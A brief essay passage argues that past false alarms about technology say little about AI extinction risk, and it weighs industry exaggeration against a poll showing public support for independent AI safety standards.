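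The record of past alarms is little help in judging the risk of human extinction. Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct alarm, so every past alarm must have been false, however great the danger was. It is some comfort that earlier machines never came close to causing extinction, but tabulators and payroll computers had no obvious way to do so.

Ahnert and colleagues stress how often the same anxiety has returned, and they warn that people in the industry have professional and commercial reasons to exaggerate. Yet they also write that the changes AI brings "may yet prove to be more radical" than any before. These positions are consistent, because exaggeration by interested parties is a reason to ignore their claims and examine the technology itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down,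 and a person could support such standards without believing any of the predictions.
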